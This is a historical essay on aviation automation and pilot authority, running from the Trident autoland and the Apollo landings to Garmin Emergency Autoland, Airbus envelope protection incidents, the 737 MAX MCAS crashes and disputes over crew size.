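In October 1962 the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations held a symposium on landing in all weathers. Its theme was "The Last Hundred Feet", and manufacturers presented their systems to more than 200 delegates and observers from sixteen countries, according to *All Weather Landing* (1962). Pilots had good reason to focus on that part of the descent. The guidance beams were least reliable there, and a pilot had almost no time to recover from a fault, since an airliner descending at 10 feet per second would reach the ground in ten seconds if it didn't flare.

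In *Fog Landings for Airliners* (1963), Stewart blamed the airlines for the delay. Stewart, who had been chief test pilot at a government research station in 1918, claimed that experimenters had made hundreds of thousands of fog landings without, as far as he knew, a serious accident. But airlines would not give up their weather minima, the visibility limits below which they did not land. Stewart thought their nervousness understandable, because a ship or a train can slow down in fog, whereas an aeroplane must keep up its speed and descend through the fog to the ground. He concluded that this "asks too much of the human nervous system" and that pilots would be happier once a machine did it.

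He had also flown automatic blind landings in a BLEU Canberra, and he found the flare "beautifully smooth and accurate" and the removal of drift almost magical. He was an enthusiast writing for a general magazine, but he had spent decades around the problem. He called the demand for trustworthy equipment "very proper" and pointed to triplication as the way to meet it.

On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident from Paris touched down automatically at Heathrow. *World's First Automatic Landing*, published by Airways, describes this as the first automatic landing on a scheduled airline service. The triplicated design became the accepted standard for landing in fog. Brown and Gurney's *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions* recalls the general international agreement that landing with less than 400 metres of visibility along the runway required a fail-operational automatic system.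 Brown and Gurney, who worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government laboratory to which BLEU belonged, were reconsidering that rule given better avionics, visual aids and airline experience.

The engineers had changed the machine to meet a sound objection, which suggests that the pilots' caution had been a judgement about its quality. Fog also removed most of the reason to defend manual landing out of pride, because a captain who refused to let the Trident land itself in thick fog could not land it himself. He would have to wait for the fog to clear or fly his passengers to another city.

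### Mercury and the right to fly

NASA designed the Mercury capsule, which carried the first Americans into space from 1961, to fly without help from its occupant, and flew chimpanzees in it before astronauts. The astronauts were military test pilots, and in 1959 one of them, Donald "Deke" Slayton, defended the pilot's place on board in a speech to the Society of Experimental Test Pilots. He was answering engineers who thought the capsule would be simpler without an astronaut, and officers who wondered whether a trained chimpanzee would do as well.

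The astronauts pressed for a window and better manual controls, and got them. In *Digital Apollo* (2008), the historian David Mindell describes this campaign as part of a longer effort by test pilots to preserve their profession as automation spread. The astronauts also had a practical case for manual control. In November 1961 controllers brought the chimpanzee Enos home after two of three planned orbits, partly because a faulty thruster was wasting fuel. John Glenn had thruster trouble three months later and completed his three orbits largely by flying the capsule himself. In 1963 Gordon Cooper's automatic control system failed, so he lined the capsule up for re-entry by hand and came down within a few miles of the recovery ship.

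Scott Carpenter's 1962 flight is the counterexample. He wasted fuel, partly by leaving two control systems on at once, and came down about 250 miles from his target. But a sensor fault in the automatic system had also forced him to align the capsule by hand, so his flight doesn't show that the automatic system would have done better alone.

### Six landings on the Moon

The lunar module, the Apollo programme's two-man landing craft, had a computer that could fly the whole descent. At about 7,000 feet the craft pitched forward so that the commander could see the ground. The computer displayed an angle, and his crewmate read it aloud. The commander found that angle on a scale etched on his window and looked through the mark to see where the computer was going to land. If he disliked the spot, he could nudge his hand controller to move the target, and the computer would fly to the new one.

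In the fully automatic mode, the computer then cancelled any remaining sideways motion and lowered the craft vertically to the surface. In the semi-manual mode, the commander tilted the craft with the hand controller to move it across the ground, while the computer adjusted the engine throttle to hold a steady rate of descent. Each click of a switch changed that rate by one foot per second. The commander's hand controller inputs still went through the computer, which fired the thrusters.

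Mindell stresses that all six commanders who landed on the Moon took over from the automatic system before touchdown. On Apollo 11, in July 1969, Neil Armstrong saw that the computer was taking him towards a large crater surrounded by boulders. Computer alarms had distracted him earlier in the descent, when he might have moved the landing target. He flew past the boulders to smoother ground and landed with less than a minute's fuel left.

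On Apollo 12, the computer took Pete Conrad almost straight to his target, a crater containing the unmanned probe Surveyor 3. The ground looked rougher than he expected, so he took over and flew round the crater to a better spot. Near the end, dust blown up by the engine hid the surface, and he finished largely on instruments. On Apollo 14, Alan Shepard steered for smoother ground and still landed closer to his target than any other commander.

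David Scott had trouble recognising his landmarks on Apollo 15 because the craters were fainter than in training. He moved the landing target repeatedly, took over, lost sight of the ground in the dust and landed on the edge of a shallow crater. The craft was left tilted about 10 degrees, with its engine nozzle damaged. John Young on Apollo 16 and Eugene Cernan on Apollo 17 moved their targets, then took over to pick a level place among craters and rocks.

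Armstrong's landing is the best evidence that the commanders were needed, because the landing radar measured height and speed but could not detect a boulder. A person had to look for hazards and choose the spot, but he could do this by moving the target while the computer kept flying. He needed to fly manually only if he noticed a hazard too late to move the target, or if he could judge the ground only from close up. By 1968 NASA had landed five of its seven uncrewed Surveyor probes, so an automatic touchdown was clearly possible, though two failures in seven attempts would have worried a crew.

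No commander let the automatic mode finish a landing, so nobody knows how well it would have done. Conditions varied considerably between flights, and Conrad and Scott kept manual control even after dust blocked their view. All six commanders took over, which suggests a settled preference for landing by hand as well as separate judgements about terrain. The astronauts also accepted danger to keep up the skill. They practised in a jet-powered training craft, and three of the five that NASA built crashed, including one that Armstrong was flying in 1968, from which he ejected safely.

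The preference was still reasonable. A commander who has trained for months to land by hand, can see the ground and has only one chance may do better to take over early than to wait and have to deal with a problem at 50 feet. The claim that the commanders were needed holds for choosing the landing place, and clearly for Armstrong, but it is much harder to establish for the last few feet of the other five landings.

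### An emergency system that conscious pilots left on

Garmin, an American avionics company, designed its Emergency Autoland to land light aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. The Air Current reported that the system was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew. The crash killed all six people aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The FAA first certified the system in 2020.

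A pilot or passenger can start Emergency Autoland with a guarded button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that the system can also start itself after erratic flying or an emergency descent, if the pilot does not respond to its checks. It then chooses an airport based on weather, wind and runway length, broadcasts its intentions, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands and stops on the runway. It does not detect other traffic, follow controllers' instructions or check whether a runway is closed.

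Regulators accepted lower reliability from Garmin's system than they require of airliner systems, where the target is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would specify which requirements they had relaxed. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the lower standard was accepted because losing the crew is a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the chance of a good outcome is already low. This reasoning is sound if the pilot is unconscious, since almost any working system is better than none, but if the pilot is fit to fly, the system has to be compared with the pilot.

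The system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were alone in a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200, climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The system announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to their employer, both pilots were fit to fly.

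The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, called reports of incapacitation incorrect. In a statement published in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), it said that the pilots had put on oxygen masks at once and that the emergency systems had engaged automatically. The company said the pilots then decided to leave Autoland on because of cloud, mountains, active icing, an unexplained loss of pressure and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems. It said they monitored the landing and were ready to take over.

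Other evidence fits that account. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot flying nearby, told AIN that he heard a man report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. AOPA, the aircraft owners' association, reports that both men left the aircraft on their own and that nobody needed treatment, but this is weaker evidence because people can recover quickly from a lack of oxygen once they breathe normally again.

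The operator's statement is less clear about how Autoland came on. The FAA says an emergency descent leads to Autoland only if the pilot fails to respond, so conscious pilots should have had a chance to stop it before it began. They may have deliberately let the sequence run, or been too busy to respond. The Air Current reported that the pilots had not spoken publicly, so their employer is the only source for the claim that they chose to leave it on.

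In their first statements, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said whether the crew had been incapacitated. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, that an emergency autoland system "was activated" and that the agency was investigating. The NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes both agencies.

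If the operator's account is right, the pilots relied on the system for a purpose the FAA had not certified. The flight manual supplement limits its use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. That would be misuse by the usual definition, although the operator invoked the captain's legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency. The crew also had to work around a design meant for frightened passengers, which let them talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the landing. The manual supplement did not mention that the system cannot break off an approach and try again.

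Some pilots praised the crew and others condemned them. Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event. Owners kept buying the system, and by June 2026 more than 2,000 aircraft had it, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). Ryan's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (2026) reported that American and European regulators approved it in September for the single-engined PC-12 PRO as well. Many of these aircraft already fly with a single pilot, so the system threatens nobody's job, unlike proposals to reduce airline crews.

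### Sight, time and a way out

A Trident captain landing in fog could see little or nothing and had a few seconds to deal with a failure. He gave up very little by accepting an automatic landing, since otherwise he had to divert to another airport, provided that the system could survive a fault without his help. An Apollo commander could see the ground for most of the final approach and had a couple of minutes to change the target or take over. He could land the craft himself, and his only other alternative to an automatic landing was to abort.

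The King Air pilots could also have flown the aircraft by hand, but they would have been doing so in cloud and ice, wearing masks, with a fault they did not understand. One broadcast gave 19 minutes to landing, so they had time to watch the system, and for most of that time they could have disconnected it and flown on. As they neared the runway, they would have had only seconds to notice any fault in the system and take over, because Garmin had not built it to the airliner standard for continuing to work after a fault.

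## Airliner computers that overrule the pilot: the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737 MAX

A Trident captain could disconnect the automatic landing system and fly by hand, with no computer between him and the control surfaces. Pilots can also disconnect the autopilot on the Airbus A320, a twin-engined airliner that entered service in 1988, but its computers still control the surfaces and keep the aircraft within set limits however hard the pilot pulls. French crews were already striking over the A320's two-pilot cockpit when it arrived. The computers' limits raised a separate objection, that the captain was responsible for the aircraft but could no longer use its full capability.

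### What the sidestick commands

On older airliners, each position of the control column corresponds to a position of the elevators. A320 pilots have a sidestick, a short handle beside the seat, and pull it back to set a load factor, which is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. In steady level flight the load factor is 1, written 1 g. At 2 g everyone on board feels twice as heavy. The computers move the elevators until the aircraft reaches the load factor the pilot has set. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the computers return the aircraft to 1 g and adjust the trim so that it holds its path. Moving the stick sideways sets a rate of roll.

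Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*, a guide drawn from Airbus's manuals, lists five protections, which cover angle of attack, load factor, pitch attitude, speed and bank. With the flaps up, the pilot cannot get more than 2.5 g or bank more than 67 degrees. Those two limits are connected, because the lift needed to stay level in a turn rises with the bank:

load factor = 1 ÷ cos(bank angle)

A level turn at 60 degrees of bank needs 2 g, and at 67 degrees it needs slightly more than 2.5 g.

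The protection against stalling has caused most of the controversy. BEA's *Final Report* (1988), the official French investigation of an A320 crash at Habsheim, gives the figures for one of the normal landing settings. Up to an angle of attack of 14.5 degrees, the stick works as usual. Beyond that, the stick controls the angle of attack directly, and pulling it fully back gives at most 17.5 degrees, which leaves a margin before the stall. The crew cannot switch this protection off, but they can inhibit a related function, alpha floor, which applies full power at 15 degrees and works only above 100 feet.

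These limits depend on sensors and computers that can fail. Airbus (2023) states that the limits survive any single failure but some or all may be lost after certain multiple failures. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes the levels of protection, which Airbus calls laws. Normal law has all the protections, alternate law has fewer, and in direct law the stick moves the surfaces much as a conventional column would. If all the computers lose power, the pilots can keep control mechanically while they restart them. On the A320, pilots keep control with the trim wheel and rudder pedals, according to FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, the manual for a simulated version of the aircraft.

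A crew therefore loses the protection when several things have already gone wrong. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330, a larger Airbus with similar controls. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law. The pilot flying pulled the nose up and held it there. Without the protection, the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

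### Hard limits and soft limits

Boeing also adopted fly-by-wire, for the 777 of 1995, but let pilots override its limits. As the aircraft approaches a limit, warnings sound and the controls become heavier. A pilot who keeps pushing can exceed the limit, and a guarded switch gives direct control of the aircraft's control surfaces. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, calls these limits "soft" and Airbus's "hard", and sets out an argument between Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft development for the American pilots' union, and John Lauber, head of Airbus's safety office in Washington.

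Rogers objected to the 2.5 g limit. Designers build in a margin of 50 per cent, so the structure should survive about 3.8 g, and a pilot about to hit a mountain might want to use that margin. He accepted that exceeding 3.8 g could damage the aircraft but said that hitting the ground would do more damage. He proposed a sidestick button that would allow an extra half g with each of two presses.

He and his colleagues could cite a China Airlines flight from 1985. The Boeing 747SP slowed down over the Pacific after an engine problem, while the autopilot used more and more aileron to keep it straight. When the autopilot reached its limits and disconnected, the aircraft rolled over and fell about six miles in two minutes. The crew pulled 5 g during the dive, which tore off much of the horizontal tail, but they landed at San Francisco.

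Lauber replied that an Airbus would never have got into that dive. Its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to regain speed. He also thought that another half g could take a pilot straight into a stall, and that Airbus had no data for training pilots to use such a button. Few airline pilots come near 2.5 g even in training. With hard limits, a frightened pilot can pull the stick fully back and get the best climb available without judging where the stall begins. The computers also retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. According to Lauber, pilots who escape from terrain this way lose less height than they would by hand.

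Lauber compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which release the wheels even if the driver keeps pressing the pedal. Rogers answered that a pilot can switch the anti-skid off. Lauber conceded that there were probably circumstances the designers had not foreseen. Rogers wanted pilots to be able to override the limits in those rare cases, but Lauber thought that, over many flights, an override would cause more harm than it prevented.

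Rogers flew the A320 himself, and his argument had nothing to do with saving jobs.

Airbus reports that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 per cent on the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. A fall that large is hard to dismiss, but these aircraft also have better displays, engines and navigation than their predecessors, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the limits. Nor can it show whether soft limits would have done as well.

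### Habsheim, 1988

On 26 June 1988 Air France flew a two-day-old A320 with 130 passengers over an air show at Habsheim, a small aerodrome in eastern France. On the way to the runway Captain Michel Asseline, who ran the airline's A320 training, told his first officer that he would fly past at 100 feet, slow to the highest angle of attack the computers allowed, and climb away. He would disable the alpha floor function, which would otherwise have added power automatically and spoiled the demonstration. He said he had done this 20 times.

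Asseline arrived with the engines idling and levelled off only at about 30 feet. A forest with trees averaging 12 metres, or about 40 feet, stood beyond the grass strip. According to the BEA, the aircraft passed 100 feet at 151 knots and was at 32 feet and 123 knots 18 seconds later. Asseline applied full power about five seconds before the tail touched the trees. From idle, the engines took four seconds to reach 67 per cent of their rated fan speed and another second to reach 83 per cent. The aircraft sank into the forest and caught fire, and a woman and two children died.

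The pilots said afterwards that the engines had not responded. The flight data recorder, the engine noise on the cockpit voice recorder and the soundtrack of a spectator's video all showed investigators that the engines had accelerated as soon as Asseline asked for power, and at the rate the regulations required. Members of the commission who flew the same manoeuvre also felt that nothing was happening, so the pilots may well have been honestly describing what they felt.

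The first reading of the data recorder garbled eight seconds of data, which the investigators attributed to dust or a fold in the tape. Asseline alleged that someone had tampered with the recorders, and a French court later convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. A pilot's review of the accident on Code7700 cautions that the television series *Mayday* interviewed Asseline at length and was sympathetic to him. The recorder data agree with a bystander's video, which is difficult to reconcile with tampering because nobody at Air France or Airbus controlled the video.

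Another suspicion is that the computers stopped him from raising the nose to clear the trees. He pulled the stick fully back only in the last two seconds, when the angle of attack was about 15 degrees, and the aircraft hit the trees before it reached the computers' 17.5-degree limit. The investigators calculated that pulling back sooner or faster would have increased drag, and that the aircraft would still have hit the trees unless he had also applied power earlier.

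The protection contributed less directly to the accident. The investigators thought the crew would probably not have considered flying so slowly so near the ground in an older airliner. Their A320 training had correctly taught them that the aircraft would not stall, but had perhaps put too little emphasis on how poorly any aircraft climbs at its minimum speed, where drag is high and the wings have no lift to spare. Asseline was one of the aircraft's strongest supporters, and the report listed his wish to defend it against criticism as a contributing factor, along with overconfidence in its new features. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, such overreliance on automation is misuse.

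### The Hudson, 2009

US Airways flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese on 15 January 2009. Captain Chesley Sullenberger glided it onto the Hudson River beside Manhattan, and all 155 people aboard survived. The aircraft stayed in normal law because he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator engine in the tail, early in the emergency. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) credited that decision with preserving the aircraft's stall protection.

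A few seconds before touchdown, the same protection held the nose down as he pulled back to flare, according to FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The aircraft had slowed to about 125 knots, and its angle of attack rose from about 8 degrees to about 13 during the final descent. It hit the water harder than he intended, and the impact damaged the rear fuselage, which let water into the cabin.

The NTSB found that pilots would understand the aircraft better if they were taught how the protection can weaken their sidestick inputs, and it recommended that Airbus operators add this to ground school. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* (2017) went further and asked why nobody had admonished Airbus for software that countered the captain's inputs. He noted that the aircraft touched down with its nose 9.5 degrees up, while Airbus recommended about 11. He blamed a function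 that damps slow swings between height and speed, and thought it should fade out near the surface.

That is a reasonable criticism of one function, but a weak case for removing the limit. Sullenberger had no thrust and was too slow, and in an aircraft without the protection, pulling all the way back could have stalled it into the river. On the A320, he could pull as far as he liked without having to think about a stall, much as Lauber had said a pilot should be able to.

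Most activations end less dramatically. In 2012 the crew of an Air France A321, a longer version of the A320, let their speed drop on the approach to Paris without noticing, and the protection activated. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records no damage. Incidents like this one seldom make the news, which makes the system easy to underrate.

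### When the computer has the wrong angle

The computers had correct angle-of-attack readings at Habsheim and on the Hudson, but on two other flights, in 2008 and 2014, incorrect readings led them to push the nose down while the plane was flying normally.

Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false values. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* records that the autopilot disconnected at 12:40:28 and that the nose dropped at 12:42:27, while the crew were still working through the warnings. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first this had no effect.

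According to the Australian investigators' report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. FlightGlobal reports that the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder plunge followed nearly three minutes later. The crew, who could not know whether a third would follow, diverted to the nearest suitable airfield.

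Because the other two data units worked properly throughout, a simple vote should have been enough to reject the false readings, but the software didn't use one for angle of attack. When one reading suddenly jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second jump arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, they accepted it as real. The computers then acted to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

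Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Airbus redesigned the algorithm. Investigators never found out why the data unit malfunctioned.

Voting failed in the opposite way on Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014. During the climb, one of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck at 4.2 degrees and another stuck at 4.6 a minute later, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. Because the two stuck sensors nearly agreed, the computers rejected the third, which was working. The Trident's designers had relied on three channels failing independently, but the same weather can freeze two vanes.

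A steady reading of 4 degrees is harmless at low speed. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computers lower the limit as the Mach number rises. Eventually the limit fell below the false reading, the protection came on, and the aircraft descended. According to the German investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015), the pilots needed about a minute to stop the descent, near 27,000 feet. They had lost 4,000 feet and had to keep pulling on the stick to stay level.

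They ended it by switching off one of the air data units. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that, with another unit already rejected, the computers no longer had enough data for normal law and dropped into alternate law, which removed the protection. The pilots had in effect found the override that Rogers wanted, by disabling healthy equipment. A European emergency directive, EASA (2012), had already told crews with blocked sensors to keep one data unit on and turn two off. But crews had to recognise the problem first, and AirlineRatings (2015) quotes the European regulator's warning after the incident that in the worst case even full back stick might not stop the descent.

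Rogers's argument looks much stronger after these two flights, though he was thinking of mountains and wake turbulence when he made it. Another crew that was flying lower and was slower to think of the data units might not have had 4,000 feet to spare.

### How MCAS worked

Pilots of Boeing's 737 still move the elevators through cables and hydraulics rather than fly-by-wire. For the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing. At a high angle of attack, these engines added lift ahead of the wing and made the nose easier to raise than on earlier 737s. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX "feels and flies like other 737s", as the company put it in a statement quoted by The Independent.

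MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface to which the elevators are hinged. It worked in the following way:

- It was active only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. One of two flight control computers ran it on each flight, and that computer read only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side.
- If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds.
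- If the pilot pressed the electric trim switch under his thumb, MCAS stopped and the stabiliser followed the switch. Five seconds after he released it, if the reading was still high, MCAS started again.

A false reading does not go away when the nose drops, so MCAS could keep activating indefinitely. Two full activations without correction would bring the stabiliser close to its limit, where the elevators could no longer hold the nose up. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut off nose-down trim. Boeing bypassed that feature for MCAS because a pilot approaching a stall would be pulling back just when the system had to work.

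To stop it for good, pilots had to move two cutout switches on the centre console, which removed power from the trim motor. They could then trim only by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing relied on one sensor because its safety assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", well short of catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within three seconds. Indonesian investigators found that assumption wrong, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. They also criticised Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the manuals and the training.

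### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. According to Fortune (2018), the sensor on the captain's side read more than 20 degrees higher than the first officer's, and only the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall.

The false angle also corrupted the captain's airspeed reading. Business Insider, following the official timeline, reports that at 6:23 his display showed 306 knots and the first officer's showed 318. Cockpit warnings indicated that the plane was flying both too slowly and too fast. Nine seconds later the captain asked for a checklist that the first officer should have known by heart, and got no answer. Then, before MCAS activated, another automatic trim function lowered the nose for 11 of the next 17 seconds. Since 737 pilots are used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, they may have found it hard to tell when a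 routine movement became a dangerous one.

According to AirInsight, MCAS first activated about five minutes after take-off and did so 26 times in all, roughly once every 16 seconds for the rest of the flight. After each activation, the captain pressed the trim switch to bring the nose back up, and he held the aircraft at around 5,000 feet for several minutes. He did not use the cutout switches. Shortly before the end he handed control to the first officer, who pressed the trim switch more briefly and did not fully reverse MCAS's nose-down trim. The aircraft dived into the sea less than 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

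A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. That captain switched off the automatic trim and flew on to Jakarta. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could therefore stop it, but only if they guessed which system to disconnect. The pilots of flight 610 did not, and they did not know what had happened on the previous flight.

### Ethiopian 302

Boeing and the American regulator then told airlines how to respond. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators ordered operators to give pilots specific instructions on unwanted stabiliser movement but did not require formal training. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions.

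Four months later, on 10 March 2019, one of the airline's MAXs left Addis Ababa at 8:38 a.m. Just after take-off the captain's sensor jumped to about 75 degrees, while the other read about 15. The trim was at 4.6 units on the cockpit scale, where lower numbers mean further nose-down.

At 8:40:00, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser to 2.1 units. The captain briefly trimmed it back to 2.4. Five seconds after he let go, MCAS activated again and moved it to 0.4, and he trimmed it back to 2.3. At 8:40:35 the first officer called for the cutout switches and the captain agreed. MCAS issued a third command a few seconds later, but the stabiliser did not move.

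They had followed their instructions, identifying and disconnecting the system within about 40 seconds. But the stabiliser was still far from where it had started, and the engines were close to take-off thrust. The aircraft accelerated, which increased the force on the tail. Aviation Safety Network records that the pilots pulled with 80 to 110 pounds, and that the nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The first officer tried the trim wheel but could not turn it at that speed, and reported that it wasn't working.

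After more than two minutes of this, at 8:43:11, the recorder shows two brief nose-up electric trim inputs, which means the crew had restored power to the motor and therefore to MCAS. Nine seconds later MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0. The aircraft dived at up to 40 degrees and hit the ground within half a minute, killing all 157 people on board.

The Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to repeated MCAS inputs that the crew could not recover from, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* (2023). The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the report neglected the crew's role. According to AIN (2022), it argued that the forces on the column would have stayed manageable if the pilots had used electric trim fully before moving the cutout switches. It also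 faulted the report for not addressing whether the pilots understood the effect of speed. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* also lists inappropriate crew actions alongside MCAS.

The NTSB is probably right about the forces. A crew who had trimmed back to 4.6 before cutting power to the trim motor would have had a nearly normal aircraft. But they would have had to follow written instructions they had never practised, while a stall warning shook the column and one display showed false speeds. Like Boeing's three-second assumption, the NTSB's argument describes what a crew could do in principle.

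### What pilots said, and what Boeing changed

Almost no pilots knew about MCAS before the Lion Air crash, so they had no chance to decide whether to trust it. When American Airlines' pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, received Boeing's description of the system in November 2018, it told its members that this was the first description any of them had seen. Later that month, in a meeting they recorded, the union's leaders told Boeing executives that pilots deserved to know what was on their aircraft. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice-president, replied that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information, and that he was not sure the knowledge would have changed the outcome. His view had some basis, because a checklist for a runaway stabiliser already existed and would have stopped MCAS. But that checklist describes trim that runs continuously, and MCAS stopped whenever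 the pilot trimmed, then started again.

After trying the accident sequence in a simulator, Sullenberger told a congressional committee in June 2019 that he could see how a crew might run out of time and altitude, even though he had known what was coming. Southwest Airlines' pilots' union sued Boeing that October, partly over the pay its members had lost while the MAX was grounded. Its complaint that Boeing had misled pilots about the aircraft did not depend on the lost pay. The pilots' anger fits Lee and See's account, in which trust rests partly on understanding how a machine works, better than it fits a general dislike of automation. Many of the pilots had been content to fly the MAX, and most went back to it.

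Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the Ethiopian crash. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. The pilot can now control the nose with the column alone, however far MCAS moves the stabiliser. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid because airlines would have to pay for it. European regulators added a procedure for silencing a stick shaker that has gone off by mistake.

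### Two ways to repair an override

After Qantas 72, Airbus corrected how its computers filtered data but did not reduce their authority or install Rogers's button. Boeing improved the data and also limited what its system could do, so that a pilot who pulls hard enough will overcome it even if both sensors are wrong. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is similarly restrained by a rule that it must "do no harm".

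Boeing's earlier argument for soft limits does not apply to MCAS. When a 777 pilot reaches a limit, he feels the controls grow heavy, knows why, and can push through at once. A MAX pilot felt the same heaviness without knowing its cause, and pulling harder didn't stop the trim. He could overrule the system only by using a pair of switches behind the throttles. The A321 crew out of Bilbao were in much the same practical position, although Airbus openly denied pilots an override.

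Hard limits have a better record than MCAS, but MCAS is a poor representative of soft limits. The 777 would be a fairer one, and none of its accidents has depended on a pilot forcing his way through a limit, whether that helped or did harm. The accidents do support a narrower claim, that a computer able to overrule the pilot needs data that one fault cannot corrupt. MCAS never had that protection, and the Airbus system lacked it on two known flights. Because the data may still be wrong, the pilot also needs a quick way to disconnect the computer, and he needs to have practised it. Rogers was right about this in 1999. Airbus replied that there was no basis for such training, but that was a reason to create one.

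## Airline pilots against flying with fewer pilots

When an airline wants a smaller crew, the people best placed to judge the danger are often the ones who stand to lose work, so it is hard to separate their safety argument from the defence of their jobs. The dispute over the A320's crew size raised this problem, whereas Ron Rogers could argue for an override button on the same aircraft without anyone suspecting that he was protecting his job.

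Early airliners carried up to five people in the cockpit. As radios and navigation aids improved, airlines dropped the radio operator and the navigator. The flight engineer lasted longest. He sat behind the pilots and looked after the engines, fuel, electrical supply and cabin pressure.

### The flight engineer's seat

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the flight engineer's job to Pan American, which in the 1930s carried mechanics to repair its aircraft in flight or at remote stops. In 1948 the American authorities required a flight engineer on transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 lb, so the first American jet airliners had one. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload and approved the twin-engined DC-9 for two pilots, followed by the Boeing 737 in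 1967.

Some of the conflict was largely about jobs. In 1961 pilots and flight engineers fought over who should occupy the third seat, and a ruling for the pilots at one airline set off labour disputes at others. United's pilots later won a third crew member on the 737, an aircraft designed for a crew of two. The arbitrators thought that an extra person would make the 737 safer while it was new, but that two should eventually be enough. When Wien Air Alaska cut its 737 crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and the dispute lasted until a presidential board persuaded them to accept the change in 1979.

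### The presidential task force of 1981

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the American pilots' union, wanted three. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. Three days later President Reagan appointed a task force to decide whether two-person crews were safe.

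Its chairman, John McLucas, had run the FAA, whose decision he was reviewing. John Lauber, then a NASA scientist, was one of its assistant technical directors. He later defended the A320's hard limits against Rogers.

ALPA and the flight engineers' union mostly argued that a third person added a margin of safety, not that two-person crews were unsafe. They said that two pilots could be overloaded when something unexpected happened, and that automatic systems were less reliable than the manufacturers claimed and often created work. They also wanted a third person to look for other aircraft in increasingly crowded skies and to help if a pilot fell ill. The airlines and manufacturers replied that the automation had proved itself, and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

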